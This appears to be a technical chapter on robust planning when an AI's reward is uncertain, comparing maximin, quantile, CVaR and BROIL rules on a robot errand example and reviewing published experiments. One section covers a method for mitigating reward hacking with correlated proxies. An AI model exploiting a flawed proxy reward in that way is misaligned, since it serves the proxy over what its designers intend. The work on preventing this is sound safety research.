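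This is good evidence that reading a hand-written reward literally can be dangerous, and that a robot can notice gaps in it. It is weaker evidence for maximin. The main experiment had no robot that inferred the posterior and then averaged over it, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the inference from that of the decision rule. (If the prior treats positive and negative weights on lava alike, the average weight is about zero, and an averaging robot would probably have walked across. But that is a prediction, and a different prior would change it.)

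The measure also favours caution, since a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect record on lava. Lava was the only new terrain on the test maps, so avoiding everything unfamiliar did no harm beyond lengthening the robot's route. With the researchers' own example of a giant pot of gold, the same caution would have been a mistake. Some samples from the posterior would make gold bad, and the worst-case planner would use only those.

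### One minimum for the plan, or one at every step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered two ways of planning for the worst sample. The first adds up the rewards along a whole trajectory under each sample and takes the lowest total:

min over w of [w · φ(s₁) + w · φ(s₂) + …]

The second takes the lowest reward at each step and then adds those up:

[min over w of w · φ(s₁)] + [min over w of w · φ(s₂)] + …

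The per-step total can never be higher, because the adversary may switch to a different sample at every step.

In a preliminary comparison, the per-step version was substantially more robust, though the researchers suspect this was a side effect of using few samples. Suppose, for example, that a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, both unfamiliar, and the robot has drawn two samples. The first gives lava −8 and ice 10, and the second gives lava 10 and ice −8. The route totals 2 under both, so the whole-trajectory version chooses it over a familiar route worth 0. Both terrains may really be worth −8, but neither sample gave both a low value. The per-step version scores the route at −16 and avoids it.

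The difference grows quickly with the number of terrains. Suppose each of ten unfamiliar terrains has an independent one-in-two chance of being bad in any given sample. With ten samples, there is about a 99 per cent chance that every terrain is bad in at least one of them, which is enough for the per-step version to treat every terrain as bad. The chance that at least one of the ten samples makes all ten terrains bad at once is only about 1 per cent.

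The per-step version is also easier to compute, because taking the minimum in each state produces a single reward function that any ordinary planner can use. But this reward function may not match any of the hypotheses. In Armstrong's two squares, the left square is worth 1 under one reward and 0 under the other, and the values are reversed for the right square. The per-step minimum is 0 in both, so the robot has no reason to visit either. Under the whole-trajectory version, the robot divides its time between them and earns something whichever reward is true.

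So the per-step version helps when there are too few samples to represent the posterior, but it plans for a combination of rewards that the evidence may rule out. It doesn't help when the list of hypotheses is short and complete, like the errand robot's.

Before taking either minimum, the researchers also had to choose a baseline for each sample's rewards, and their results depended on that choice.

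### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also plan against an infinite set of rewards but restrict the adversary differently. They start with a proxy reward and a *reference policy*, an existing policy that is reasonably safe. The set contains every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is a given value r on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This requirement links the rewards of different states, so the adversary can't make them all terrible at once.

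To simplify the algebra, shift and stretch the proxy P so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and do the same for each candidate R. (This doesn't change which policy is best.) Every R with correlation r can then be written as

R = rP + √(1 − r²) D

where D also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The first part is fixed, and the adversary can choose only D.

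Let L be the ratio between the time the new policy spends on a given action in a given state and the time the reference policy spends on it. The new policy's return under D is the average of L × D over the reference policy's behaviour. To make this as low as possible, the adversary gives D its lowest values where L is unusually high, so the new policy is punished for going where the reference policy rarely goes. It can't use the part of L that lines up with P, because D has to be uncorrelated with P. Working this through gives the policy's worst-case return:

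r p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

Here p is the policy's average proxy reward, and χ² is the variance of L, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. The formula removes the search over infinitely many rewards, so the agent can train on it directly.

The formula is also a lower bound on the policy's improvement in true reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The bound holds if the true reward is in the set and the policy stays within the states and actions that the reference policy visits. A policy with p above zero is therefore certain to be an improvement only if χ² is less than p²/(1 − r²). For a policy that gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward, χ² must be below 21 if r is 0.9, and below 4.8 if r is 0.4. Such a gain requires a χ² of at least 4, so with the weaker proxy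 the improvement is certain only if χ² is between 4 and 4.8.

Correlation under the reference policy doesn't constrain rewards for states and actions that the policy never visits, so the adversary can make those rewards arbitrarily low. A strict maximin agent must therefore avoid all such states and actions. If the reference policy had only ever walked on dirt and grass, for example, the agent could never step on lava.

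In practice, a neural network has to estimate L, and it can miss rare states. Liu and colleagues compared their method with occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), an earlier method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy. They found that ORPO's policies still visited some unfamiliar regions because ORPO gave the network too little training to estimate L well.

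The table shows their results in five simulated tasks. Scores are relative to the reference policy, which scores 0. The worst-case scores leave out any state or action that the reference policy never visited.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
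| Pandemic policy | Omits political cost | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose control | Uses expected patient cost instead of a blood-glucose measure | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | Gives a bonus at the sprinkler | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language-model training | Uses a much smaller reward model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min has the better worst case in all five tasks, often by a huge margin, but ORPO has the higher true reward in three. The true-reward comparison favors ORPO, because its settings came from a search that used the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. In the pandemic task, max-min did better than the reference policy and ORPO did worse, which is the kind of failure the method should prevent.

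Every worst-case score for max-min is below zero. The reference policy scores zero on the same formula because its p and χ² are both zero, so a perfect maximin planner would have scored at least zero, since it could have kept the reference policy. Training therefore did not produce the maximin plan in any of the five tasks. The trained policies did improve the true reward in all five, but the lower bound doesn't guarantee this.

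The tomato task also shows how much can depend on unvisited states. A version of ORPO with a better-trained network had a worst case of −1.09, ahead of max-min's −1.37. But it spent about three times as much time on states and actions that the reference policy never visited, although the share was tiny for both. Max-min comes out ahead only if the worst reward on those states and actions is below about −13,500 standard deviations. An unconstrained adversary would certainly go that low, but a designer might find it hard to believe that the true reward does.

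The method also needs a value for r, and there is no established way to choose one. In the tomato task, on the original scale, the reference policy's true reward was 5.96, and max-min reached 8.24 with r set to 0.4. Max-min's reward fell to 0.37 with r at 0.9, as one might expect from trusting the proxy too much, and to 0.13 with r at 0.1, the most cautious setting. In theory, an agent that cautious should have stayed close to the reference policy, so the low reward at 0.1 looks like another failure of training.

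Liu and colleagues got better guarantees from a smaller set of rewards, which allowed only weighted sums of the proxy's features with no negative weights, much as Syed and Schapire had done. Policies trained this way had worst-case returns over the smaller set of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. Both are positive, so the policies are certain to beat the reference policy if the true reward is in the set. But the true rewards in these tasks depend on features that the proxy leaves out. When the researchers built the set from the true reward's features, the same policies' worst-case returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

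## Planning for the bad tail: quantiles and CVaR

The quantile objective and CVaR are compromises between averaging and maximin. Both score a plan by its returns over the worst fraction q of the posterior. The quantile objective uses the return at the edge of this tail, while CVaR uses the average return within it.

### The return at the edge of the tail

Let X be a plan's return when the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. It takes the value u_π · R_i with probability p_i, the posterior probability of hypothesis i. The quantile at level q is the highest return that the plan reaches with probability at least 1 − q:

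VaR_q(X) = the largest y for which P(X ≥ y) ≥ 1 − q

(Many papers write α for 1 − q, so their α = 0.95 is a q of 0.05.)

The shortcut returns at least 10 with probability 0.80, at least 2 with probability 0.95, and never less than −20. Its 10 per cent quantile is 2, and its 25 per cent quantile is 10. The detour's corresponding quantiles are 5 and 6, and waiting always scores 0. So the robot takes the detour if q is 0.10 and the shortcut if q is 0.25. If q is below 0.05, each plan's quantile is its worst return, and the robot waits. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), which plans for a quantile over a finite list of scenarios, likewise notes that the rule becomes worst-case planning when α reaches 1.

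At exactly q = 0.20, the robot's choice depends on how the quantile is defined. The definition above gives 6 for the detour and 10 for the shortcut, so the robot would take the shortcut. Another common definition, the lowest return at which the cumulative probability reaches q, gives 5 and 2, so the robot would take the detour. This ambiguity is rare with continuous distributions but quite likely with a short list of hypotheses and round probabilities.

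*Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) studies agents that plan this way when the rewards or the transitions are uncertain. The agent chooses a policy and a number y together, making y as large as possible while keeping the posterior probability that the return is at least y at or above 1 − q. The designer gets a policy and a guarantee such as "at least 5 points, with 95 per cent probability". *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) lists this lower bound as one of the practical advantages over planning for the average.

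The 95 per cent guarantee depends on the posterior, so if the 0.05 probability on H3 is a designer's guess, the guarantee is a guess too. The robot cannot check the 95 per cent figure by repeating the errand, because the same hypothesis is true on every trip.

Ranking plans by quantile also requires less information about the returns than ranking them by average. A designer who averages has to decide whether ruin counts as −20 or −57, because the choice of plan depends on it. The shortcut's 10 per cent quantile is 2 either way, so a designer who uses that quantile needs to know that ruin is worse than the other results, but not how much worse. Any change to the returns that preserves their order across all plans and hypotheses also preserves the ranking of the plans by quantile. The designer still has to know whether a return under one hypothesis is better than a return under another.

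### Losses beyond the edge

A quantile rule doesn't use the size of the worst losses, so making those losses larger doesn't change its choice. With q at 0.25, the robot takes the shortcut, and it would still take it if the return under H3 were −2,000, even though the shortcut's average return would then be −91.7.

This gets worse when the agent can search many plans. Suppose a second shortcut has returns of 10.1, 2 and −2,000. Its 25 per cent quantile is a tenth of a point higher than the first shortcut's, so the robot chooses it and accepts an extra loss of 1,980 points under H3. An agent that searches thousands of plans for the highest quantile will accept any loss in the tail below it for even a tiny increase in the quantile.

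Brown and colleagues reject the quantile objective partly for this reason, especially where disasters are rare. A designer could reduce q to 0.04 so that the objective accounts for H3, but the robot would then wait.

### Why quantiles are hard to optimise

Suppose an agent has 100 equally likely samples of the reward function and plans for the 5 per cent quantile. It can ignore five samples and maximise its worst return on the other 95. If it knew which five to ignore, it could find the plan with the linear program for maximin. But the best five to ignore depend on the plan, and there are about 75 million ways to choose them. With 2,000 samples and q = 0.01, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ ways to choose the 20 samples to ignore.

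A count like this doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because an algorithm might avoid most of the cases. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, report that Delage and Mannor proved the problem NP-hard for general reward distributions, even when the agent knows all the transition probabilities. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

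The problem becomes much easier if the posterior over rewards is Gaussian. Let R̄ be the mean reward function and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each reward is and how the uncertainties are related. A plan's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so it's also Gaussian, with mean u · R̄ and variance uᵀΣu. Its quantile is

VaR_q = u · R̄ − z_q √(uᵀΣu)

where z_q is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the edge of the tail, about 1.64 for q = 0.05. For any q below one half, this is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle efficiently.

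But *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) objects that the method needs the precise distribution of the rewards. The right mean and variance aren't enough. The shortcut has a mean of 7.3 and a standard deviation of 6.88, and the detour has a mean of 5.45 and a standard deviation of 1.75. If both returns were Gaussian, their 25 per cent quantiles would be 2.7 and 4.3, and the robot would take the detour. The true quantiles are 10 and 6, which favour the shortcut. The wrong distribution makes the robot more careful here because the standard deviation includes the −20 that the true quantile leaves out. But unexpectedly good results, like the pot of gold, also raise the standard deviation, so they would count against a plan too.

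A more general workaround turns the quantile problem into a maximin problem. The agent builds a set that contains the truth with, say, 95 per cent probability, and then plans for its worst member. The resulting value is a lower bound on the quantile, but it can be far too low. Cousins, Lobo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the usual sets, Bayesian credible regions, are often unnecessarily large.

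If the reward has 100 uncertain weights with a joint Gaussian distribution, an ellipsoid around the mean that contains all of them at once with 95 per cent probability has to extend about 11.2 standard deviations in every direction. Planning for the worst point in it means valuing a plan at 11.2 standard deviations below its mean return, although the plan's true 5 per cent quantile is only 1.64 standard deviations below. The gap is this large because the quantile depends only on the plan's return, and most rewards outside the ellipsoid would not give that plan a low return.

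### Averaging over the tail

CVaR avoids both problems by averaging over the whole tail. At q = 0.20, the shortcut's worst 20 per cent consists of H3, with 5 points of probability, and H2, with 15:

(0.05 × (−20) + 0.15 × 2) / 0.20 = −3.5

The same calculation gives 3.25 for the detour and 0 for waiting, so the robot takes the detour. If ruin counted as −2,000, the shortcut's CVaR would fall to −498.5.

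| q | Quantiles of A, B, C | Choice | CVaR of A, B, C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0, −2, −20 | A | 0, −2, −20 | A |
| 0.10 | 0, 5, 2 | B | 0, 1.5, −9 | B |
| 0.25 | 0, 6, 10 | C | 0, 3.8, −0.8 | B |
| 0.60 | 0, 6, 10 | C | 0, 5.1, 5.5 | C |

A robot that plans for CVaR waits if q is below 0.07, takes the detour if q is between 0.07 and about 0.54, and takes the shortcut above that. A robot that plans for the quantile switches to the shortcut at a much lower q, 0.20, because at that point H3 and H2 both drop out of the calculation.

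To search for the plan with the best CVaR, an agent needs a formula that doesn't require it to sort the hypotheses again for every plan. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, developed one for investment portfolios. For returns, where higher is better, it reads:

CVaR_q(X) = max over σ of σ − (1/q) · E[(σ − X)₊]

Here σ is a trial value for the edge of the tail. The shortfall (σ − X)₊ is the amount by which the return falls below σ, or zero if the return is higher. E averages the shortfall over the posterior, and dividing by q turns this into an average over the tail alone.

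Raising σ by one point adds one point to the first term. It also adds one point to the shortfall under every hypothesis whose return is below σ, which lowers the objective by P(X < σ)/q. So raising σ increases the objective until the hypotheses with returns below σ make up a share q of the probability. The best σ is therefore the q-quantile, which the agent gets as a by-product.

For the shortcut at q = 0.20, the two rival definitions of the quantile give σ = 2 and σ = 10, but CVaR is the same with either. With σ = 2, there is a shortfall of 22 under H3 and none under the other hypotheses, so the formula gives 2 − (0.05 × 22)/0.20 = −3.5. With σ = 10, it gives 10 − (0.05 × 30 + 0.15 × 8)/0.20 = −3.5.

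A simpler definition of CVaR is the average of all returns at or below the quantile. This works for continuous distributions but can fail badly for a list of hypotheses. If the shortcut's 20 per cent quantile is 10, all its returns are at or below the quantile, so its "tail average" is its full average of 7.3. The detour's tail average is 5.45, so a robot using this definition would take the shortcut at a setting meant to make it careful. Bayesian IRL usually produces a list of samples, so Brown and colleagues use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula instead.

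CVaR also gives a lower bound on the quantile, because the average of the tail can't be higher than the return at its edge. A CVaR of 3.25 at q = 0.20 therefore means that the detour returns at least 3.25 with a probability of at least 80 per cent. This bound is loose, since the detour returns at least 5 with a probability of 95 per cent. With a Gaussian posterior, the two rules hardly differ. At q = 0.05, CVaR subtracts 2.06 standard deviations from the mean and the quantile rule subtracts 1.64, so CVaR is equivalent to a 2 per cent quantile. The choice between them matters most when a few hypotheses are far worse than the rest.

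### Hedging and coherence

Suppose plan D returns −20 under one hypothesis and 10 under all the others. Plan E has the same returns, but its bad hypothesis is a different one. Each bad hypothesis has a probability of 0.04. Both plans have a 5 per cent quantile of 10, because each has less than a 5 per cent chance of returning −20.

Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between D and E. Its expected return is −5 under either bad hypothesis, and the two have a combined probability of 0.08, so the 5 per cent quantile falls from 10 to −5. The quantile objective therefore ranks this hedge below either plan alone, which violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion. CVaR at q = 0.05, however, rises from −14 for either plan alone to −5 for the mixture.

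CVaR never penalises hedging because it is *concave*, meaning that a mixture of two plans scores at least as high as the corresponding average of their scores. Concavity also makes the best plan easier to find. Quantiles can have many separate peaks across the space of plans, so an agent that improves its plan in small steps may stop at one peak and miss a higher one. With a concave function, the agent ends up at the best plan because there are no lower peaks to stop at.

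CVaR is also a *coherent* risk measure, a term that Philippe Artzner and three colleagues introduced in finance in 1999. Applied to plans and hypotheses, a coherent score satisfies four conditions:

- If one plan returns at least as much as another under every hypothesis, its score is at least as high.
- Adding the same constant to a plan's return under every hypothesis adds that constant to its score.
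- Doubling all of a plan's returns doubles its score, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- If an agent carries out two plans side by side and adds up their returns, the combined score is at least the sum of the separate scores.

The quantile satisfies the first three conditions but not the fourth. Carrying out D and E together returns −10 with probability 0.08 and 20 otherwise, so the 5 per cent quantile of the total is −10, although the separate quantiles add up to 20.

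The average and the worst case are also coherent, so coherence alone is no reason to prefer CVaR to them. Coherence also doesn't prevent the arbitrary zero point of each reward function from affecting the choice of plan. The second condition covers only a constant added under every hypothesis, and adding a constant under just one can change the plan that CVaR selects.

### CVaR as a limited worst case

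CVaR can also be written as a game against an adversary who may change the probabilities, but only within limits:

CVaR_q(X) = min over w of w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + w_N X_N

subject to 0 ≤ w_i ≤ p_i/q for every i, and w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N = 1

X_i is the plan's return under hypothesis i, and w_i is the weight the adversary gives that hypothesis. The adversary can raise any hypothesis's probability by a factor of up to 1/q. It does the most damage by putting as much weight as it can on the plan's worst hypothesis, then on the second worst, and so on until the weights sum to 1. The result is the plan's average return over the worst share q of the posterior. At q = 0.20, the weight can be at most 0.25 on H3 and 0.75 on H2, so the shortcut's CVaR is 0.25 × (−20) + 0.75 × 2 = −3.5, as before.

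At q = 1, the adversary can't move any weight, so CVaR is the plain average. As q gets smaller, the adversary can move more weight, and CVaR approaches the worst case. With a short list of hypotheses, CVaR equals the worst case well before q reaches zero. Once q is 0.05 or less, the adversary can put all the weight on H3, and the robot with an errand behaves exactly like a maximin robot.

CVaR satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. Their theorem does not specify which set of distributions to use, and CVaR determines that set for any posterior and any q.

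This makes the robot's choice less dependent on the 0.05 probability of H3. Suppose probability moves between H1 and H3 while H2 stays at 0.15. At q = 0.20, the robot takes the detour for any probability of H3 from zero up to about 0.14, so it makes the same choice whether the right figure is 0.01 or 0.10. The range is this wide partly because the detour is such a good compromise, and it might be much narrower for other sets of plans.

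The limit on the adversary is also rather crude, because the same factor applies to every hypothesis. A designer may have good evidence for the probability of H2 and almost none for the probability of H3, but by using a single q, the designer treats both numbers as equally doubtful. If the designer gives H3 a probability of 0.001 when it should be 0.05, the adversary can raise it only to 0.005 at q = 0.20.

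### Weights from worst to best

The four rules also differ in how they weight a plan's returns when sorted from worst to best. Averaging weights every percentile equally. Maximin puts all the weight on the worst return, the quantile objective puts it all on the return at level q, and CVaR spreads it evenly over the worst share q.

In *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (2012), Chen and Bowling call rules of this kind percentile measures and give a condition under which an agent can approximate the best plan efficiently. The weight must never increase from a worse percentile to a better one, and it must not vary too wildly. CVaR and maximin can meet this condition. The quantile objective can't, because it gives weight to level q but none to worse levels, which is also why it ignores the shortcut's −2,000.

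Their best-known example is the *k-of-N* measure. The agent draws N hypotheses from the posterior, finds the k of them under which its plan does worst, and picks one of those k at random. The plan's score is its expected return under the hypothesis picked. With a 1-of-5 measure, the shortcut scores −0.36 and the detour 3.74, so the robot takes the detour. This measure is milder than CVaR at q = 0.20, because all five draws are H1 about a third of the time. Larger values of k and N with the same ratio come closer to CVaR.

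Chen and Bowling treat the draw as a move by an opponent and solve the resulting game with counterfactual regret minimisation, in which each side repeatedly shifts towards choices that would have given it a better result. When only the rewards are uncertain, the running time grows polynomially with the number of states and steps. When the transitions are uncertain too, it can grow exponentially with the number of steps, because the agent's best action may depend on everything that has happened so far.

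### BROIL

Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), finds the best plan for CVaR with a single linear program. It takes N samples of the reward function, from a posterior or a prior, and maximises a mixture of the average and CVaR:

maximise λ(p₁X₁ + … + p_N X_N) + (1 − λ)[σ − (1/q)(p₁z₁ + … + p_N z_N)]

subject to z_i ≥ σ − X_i and z_i ≥ 0 for every hypothesis i,

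where X_i = u · R_i. The solver chooses u, σ and the shortfalls z_i together. The constraints on u are the same as in the linear program for maximin. Unlike B in that program, σ can exceed the return under hypothesis i, but each point of shortfall costs p_i/q.

λ runs from 0 (pure CVaR) to 1 (plain averaging). Brown and colleagues include the average because CVaR alone leaves out everything above the tail. If the shortcut returned 1,000 points under H1 instead of 10, its CVaR at q = 0.20 would still be −3.5, and the robot would still take the detour. Brown and colleagues warn that an agent that considers only improbable disasters may behave absurdly, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. With any λ above 0, the return under H1 affects the shortcut's score. For the original errand at q = 0.20, the robot switches to the shortcut once λ exceeds about 0.78.

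Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state, the agent can replace the worn parts or do nothing. The cost of replacement follows a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing is low on average but has a long tail, which gets longer as the machine ages. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from these distributions and set α to 0.99, so CVaR averaged over each policy's 20 worst samples.

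With λ at 1, the agent never replaced anything, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. With λ at 0, it always replaced the parts in the oldest state and sometimes replaced them in the second and third. The policies for λ between 0 and 1 gave up a little expected return for a large improvement in CVaR.

The random replacements are a hedge, because neglect is expensive under some samples and replacement is expensive under others.

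The experiment shows that the linear program produces the intended range of behaviour. It can't show that the careful policies are better, because no reward function in the test was the true one. The tail also rests on only 20 samples. A reward function with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has an 82 per cent chance of appearing in none of the 2,000 samples, however terrible it is. And since the solver looks for the policy whose worst samples are mildest, it will tend to find one whose tail looks better than it really is, much as the optimiser's curse predicts for averages. More samples would reduce both problems. (A second experiment, with an ambiguous demonstration, depends largely on the baseline that the researchers subtracted from each return.)

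Adding samples takes fairly little extra compute. On a laptop, the program took about two minutes to find a policy for a grid with 3,600 states. An earlier method that applied CVaR to randomness in outcomes took two hours on a grid of similar size. Uncertainty about the reward is easier to handle because the solver needs only the expected return under each hypothesis, which is linear in u, while the spread of outcomes under a single hypothesis is not.

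### From linear programs to trial and error

BROIL needs a list of every state and the exact transition probabilities, which rules out most robots and video games. Javed and colleagues extended it to agents that learn by trial and error. Their method, PG-BROIL, uses a policy gradient, which means that the agent repeatedly tries its current policy and adjusts it slightly in the direction that raises its score. Each round has four steps:

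1. The agent runs its current policy and records what happens.
2. It scores the same recordings under every reward hypothesis, which gives it a return X_i for each one.
3. It tries each of these N returns as σ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and keeps the best.
4. It adjusts the policy to increase the returns, giving each hypothesis a weight of p_i(λ + (1 − λ)/q) if its return is at or below σ, and λp_i otherwise.

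The agent therefore works hardest on the hypotheses under which it is currently doing badly. It doesn't need extra experience, because it can reuse each recording for all N hypotheses.

The formula's weights are slightly wrong at the edge of the tail. For the shortcut at q = 0.10 and λ = 0, the tail contains all 5 percentage points of H3's probability but only 5 of H2's 15, so the two hypotheses should count equally. The formula gives H2 a weight of 1.5 and H3 a weight of 0.5 because it includes all of H2, the hypothesis at the edge. The error is negligible with thousands of equally likely samples, but with a handful of hypotheses it can point the agent in the wrong direction.

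In the first set of tests, Javed and colleagues supplied the probabilities themselves. In one task, which resembles the errand, a robot has to reach a goal and grey regions lie in its way. Entering them adds 40 or 50 points with a combined probability of 0.7, makes no difference with a probability of 0.2, and subtracts 40 or 500 points with a probability of 0.05 each. On average, entering adds 5 points. The robot drove straight through when λ was high, and took a longer route that avoided almost all of the grey when λ was low. The trade-off also appeared in a task where a cart balances a pole, and a robot arm entered an uncertain region less often when λ was low.

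Training became unstable when λ was close to 0. In the task with the grey regions, the policy trained on pure CVaR (λ = 0) had a worse average and a worse CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2. With a perfect planner, the λ = 0 policy would have the highest CVaR. Javed and colleagues suspect that the abrupt change in weight at σ causes the instability. But they got similar results with a smooth alternative to CVaR, so the abrupt change may not be the whole explanation.

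In the second set of tests, the agent inferred its posterior from a few human preferences between demonstrations. The most useful comparison is with Bayesian REX, which infers the posterior the same way but plans for the mean reward. The table gives averages per episode, with standard deviations.

| Task | Measure | Mean reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rubbish | Pieces collected | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 8.4 ± 0.5 |
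| Collecting rubbish | Steps in the forbidden border | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Moving a robot arm | Steps at the target | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |
| Moving a robot arm | Steps in the uncertain region | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |

In the robot arm task, none of the demonstrations entered the uncertain region, so it was good under some reward hypotheses and bad under others. Its mean reward across the hypotheses was slightly positive, and an arm that planned for the mean often entered it. With PG-BROIL, the arm mostly stayed out and spent about as much time at the target.

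The rubbish result is more surprising, because the careful robot did more work. The demonstrations never showed whether people valued picking up rubbish or just staying inside the white area, and the mean reward gave roughly equal weight to both. Many individual hypotheses made the white area worthless or bad, so a robot that had to do well under those hypotheses couldn't just stay there. But a robot that plans perfectly for the mean reward would also pick up rubbish, since it can do so without leaving the white area. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from how easily the two robots learned, not from what the two rules recommend.

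PG-BROIL also won clearly at the Atari game Boxing, averaging 23.9, while none of the five other methods scored above 1.7. But for Boxing and the rubbish task, Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of λ, which was 0.3 in one and 0.8 in the other. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't pick λ by looking at the score. The robot arm and Boxing results also come from only three training runs each.

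Risk-Averse Imitation Learning, one of the other methods, also uses CVaR, but applies it to random variation in outcomes under a single learned reward. It collected 1.1 pieces of rubbish, the fewest of any method. It differs from PG-BROIL in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this difference, but guarding against bad luck under one reward didn't protect it from having learned the wrong reward.

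*Learning to be cautious*, published in 2025, returns to the k-of-N measure and combines Chen and Bowling's algorithm with an ensemble of neural networks that represents the agent's uncertainty. The first task is a single choice in which one action is obviously the careful one. In later tasks, the careful action depends on the situation, and in the last, a driving task on a grid, the agent has to plan several steps ahead to be careful. The agent became more cautious as it trained. The tasks are deliberately simple, but they test whether an agent can work out which of its actions is safe, as it may first have to do in an unfamiliar place. The errand example doesn't test this because the robot has "wait" on its list of plans from the start.

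## Where to set zero: baselines and regret

The errand table gives waiting a return of 0 under all three hypotheses. Nothing the robot has learned about people's preferences supports putting the zeros there. Moving them can change which plan is best under maximin, the quantile objective and CVaR.

### Why the evidence leaves the zero open

Comparisons between attempts reveal only differences in value. So a designer can add a constant to every plan's return under one hypothesis (a *translation*) without changing how well that hypothesis fits the evidence.

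A designer can translate a hypothesis by changing its reward function in either of two ways. The simpler is to add a constant c to the reward at every step, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constant shift. In a task that never ends, this adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the return of every plan, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.95, an extra 1.25 points per step adds 25 points to every return.

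The other way is *potential shaping*. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Under potential shaping, the first step of any trajectory adds −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁), the second adds −γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, so every plan's return changes by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues note that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

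More demonstrations don't help, because in Bayesian IRL the probability of an expert's action depends on how its Q* compares with that of the other actions in the same state. Each change moves Q* by the same amount for every action in a state, so the probabilities stay the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a similar result for inverse reward design. Shifting all the features in the training environment by a fixed vector doesn't change the posterior, because it multiplies the numerator and the normalising constant by the same factor.

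### How a translation changes the plan

Suppose the designer adds 25 to every return under H3.

| Plan | H1 | H2 | H3 | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| B: detour | 6 | 5 | 23 | 5 |
| C: shortcut | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

H3 still ranks waiting first and the shortcut last, with the same gaps between the plans. The robot has learned nothing new about the ground, but maximin now picks the detour instead of waiting. At q = 0.04, the quantile objective and CVaR make the same switch.

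A larger q doesn't remove the problem. If the designer instead subtracts 20 from every return under H1 in the original table, most of each plan's tail comes from H1, which favours the shortcut. The quantile objective at q = 0.10 and CVaR at q = 0.20 both switch from the detour to the shortcut.

The expected-value rule is immune, because adding 25 under H3 raises every plan's average by the same 1.25 points.

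Subtracting a large enough constant from every return under one hypothesis makes maximin choose the best plan under that hypothesis. If the designer subtracts 1,000 from every return under H2, every plan has its lowest return there, so maximin picks the detour, which is the best plan under H2. Doing the same to H1 produces the shortcut, and doing it to H3 produces waiting. A hypothesis may therefore be the worst case only because its zero was set lowest.

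### Subtracting a baseline

The designer can fix the zeros by choosing a *baseline*, a reference plan whose return is subtracted from every plan's return under each hypothesis. A constant added to one hypothesis then cancels, because it raises the plan and the baseline equally. But the result now depends on the choice of baseline:

| Baseline | Lowest score of A, B, C | Maximin | CVaR (q = 0.20) | Expected value |
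|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 0, −2, −20 | A | B | C |
| B: detour | −6, 0, −18 | B | B | C |
| C: shortcut | −10, −4, 0 | C | C | C |

Maximin picks the baseline every time. This is an instance of a general result: *the baseline is a maximin plan unless some other plan beats it under every hypothesis.*

After the subtraction, the baseline scores 0 under every hypothesis, so its lowest score is 0. Another plan has a higher lowest score only if it scores above 0, and so beats the baseline, under every hypothesis. If no plan does that, the baseline is at least tied for first place.

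Therefore, under maximin, no other plan can beat a baseline that is best under at least one hypothesis. In the errand, each plan is best under one hypothesis, so the designer chooses the robot's plan by choosing the baseline. CVaR is less rigid because a plan only has to beat the baseline on average over its own worst share of the posterior. With waiting as the baseline, the detour does this comfortably at q = 0.20.

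The original errand table already used waiting as its baseline, so the robot's choice to wait under maximin depended as much on the zeros in the first row as on the rule. Similarly, the low-impact AI tends to stay off because its designers scored shutting down as 0 under every utility function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the two-action version of this result. If we shift the features so that the second action's features are all zero, a worst-case planner will take the second action unless the first has higher reward under every reward function sampled from the posterior. They call this clearly undesirable because the zero point of a feature is typically arbitrary.

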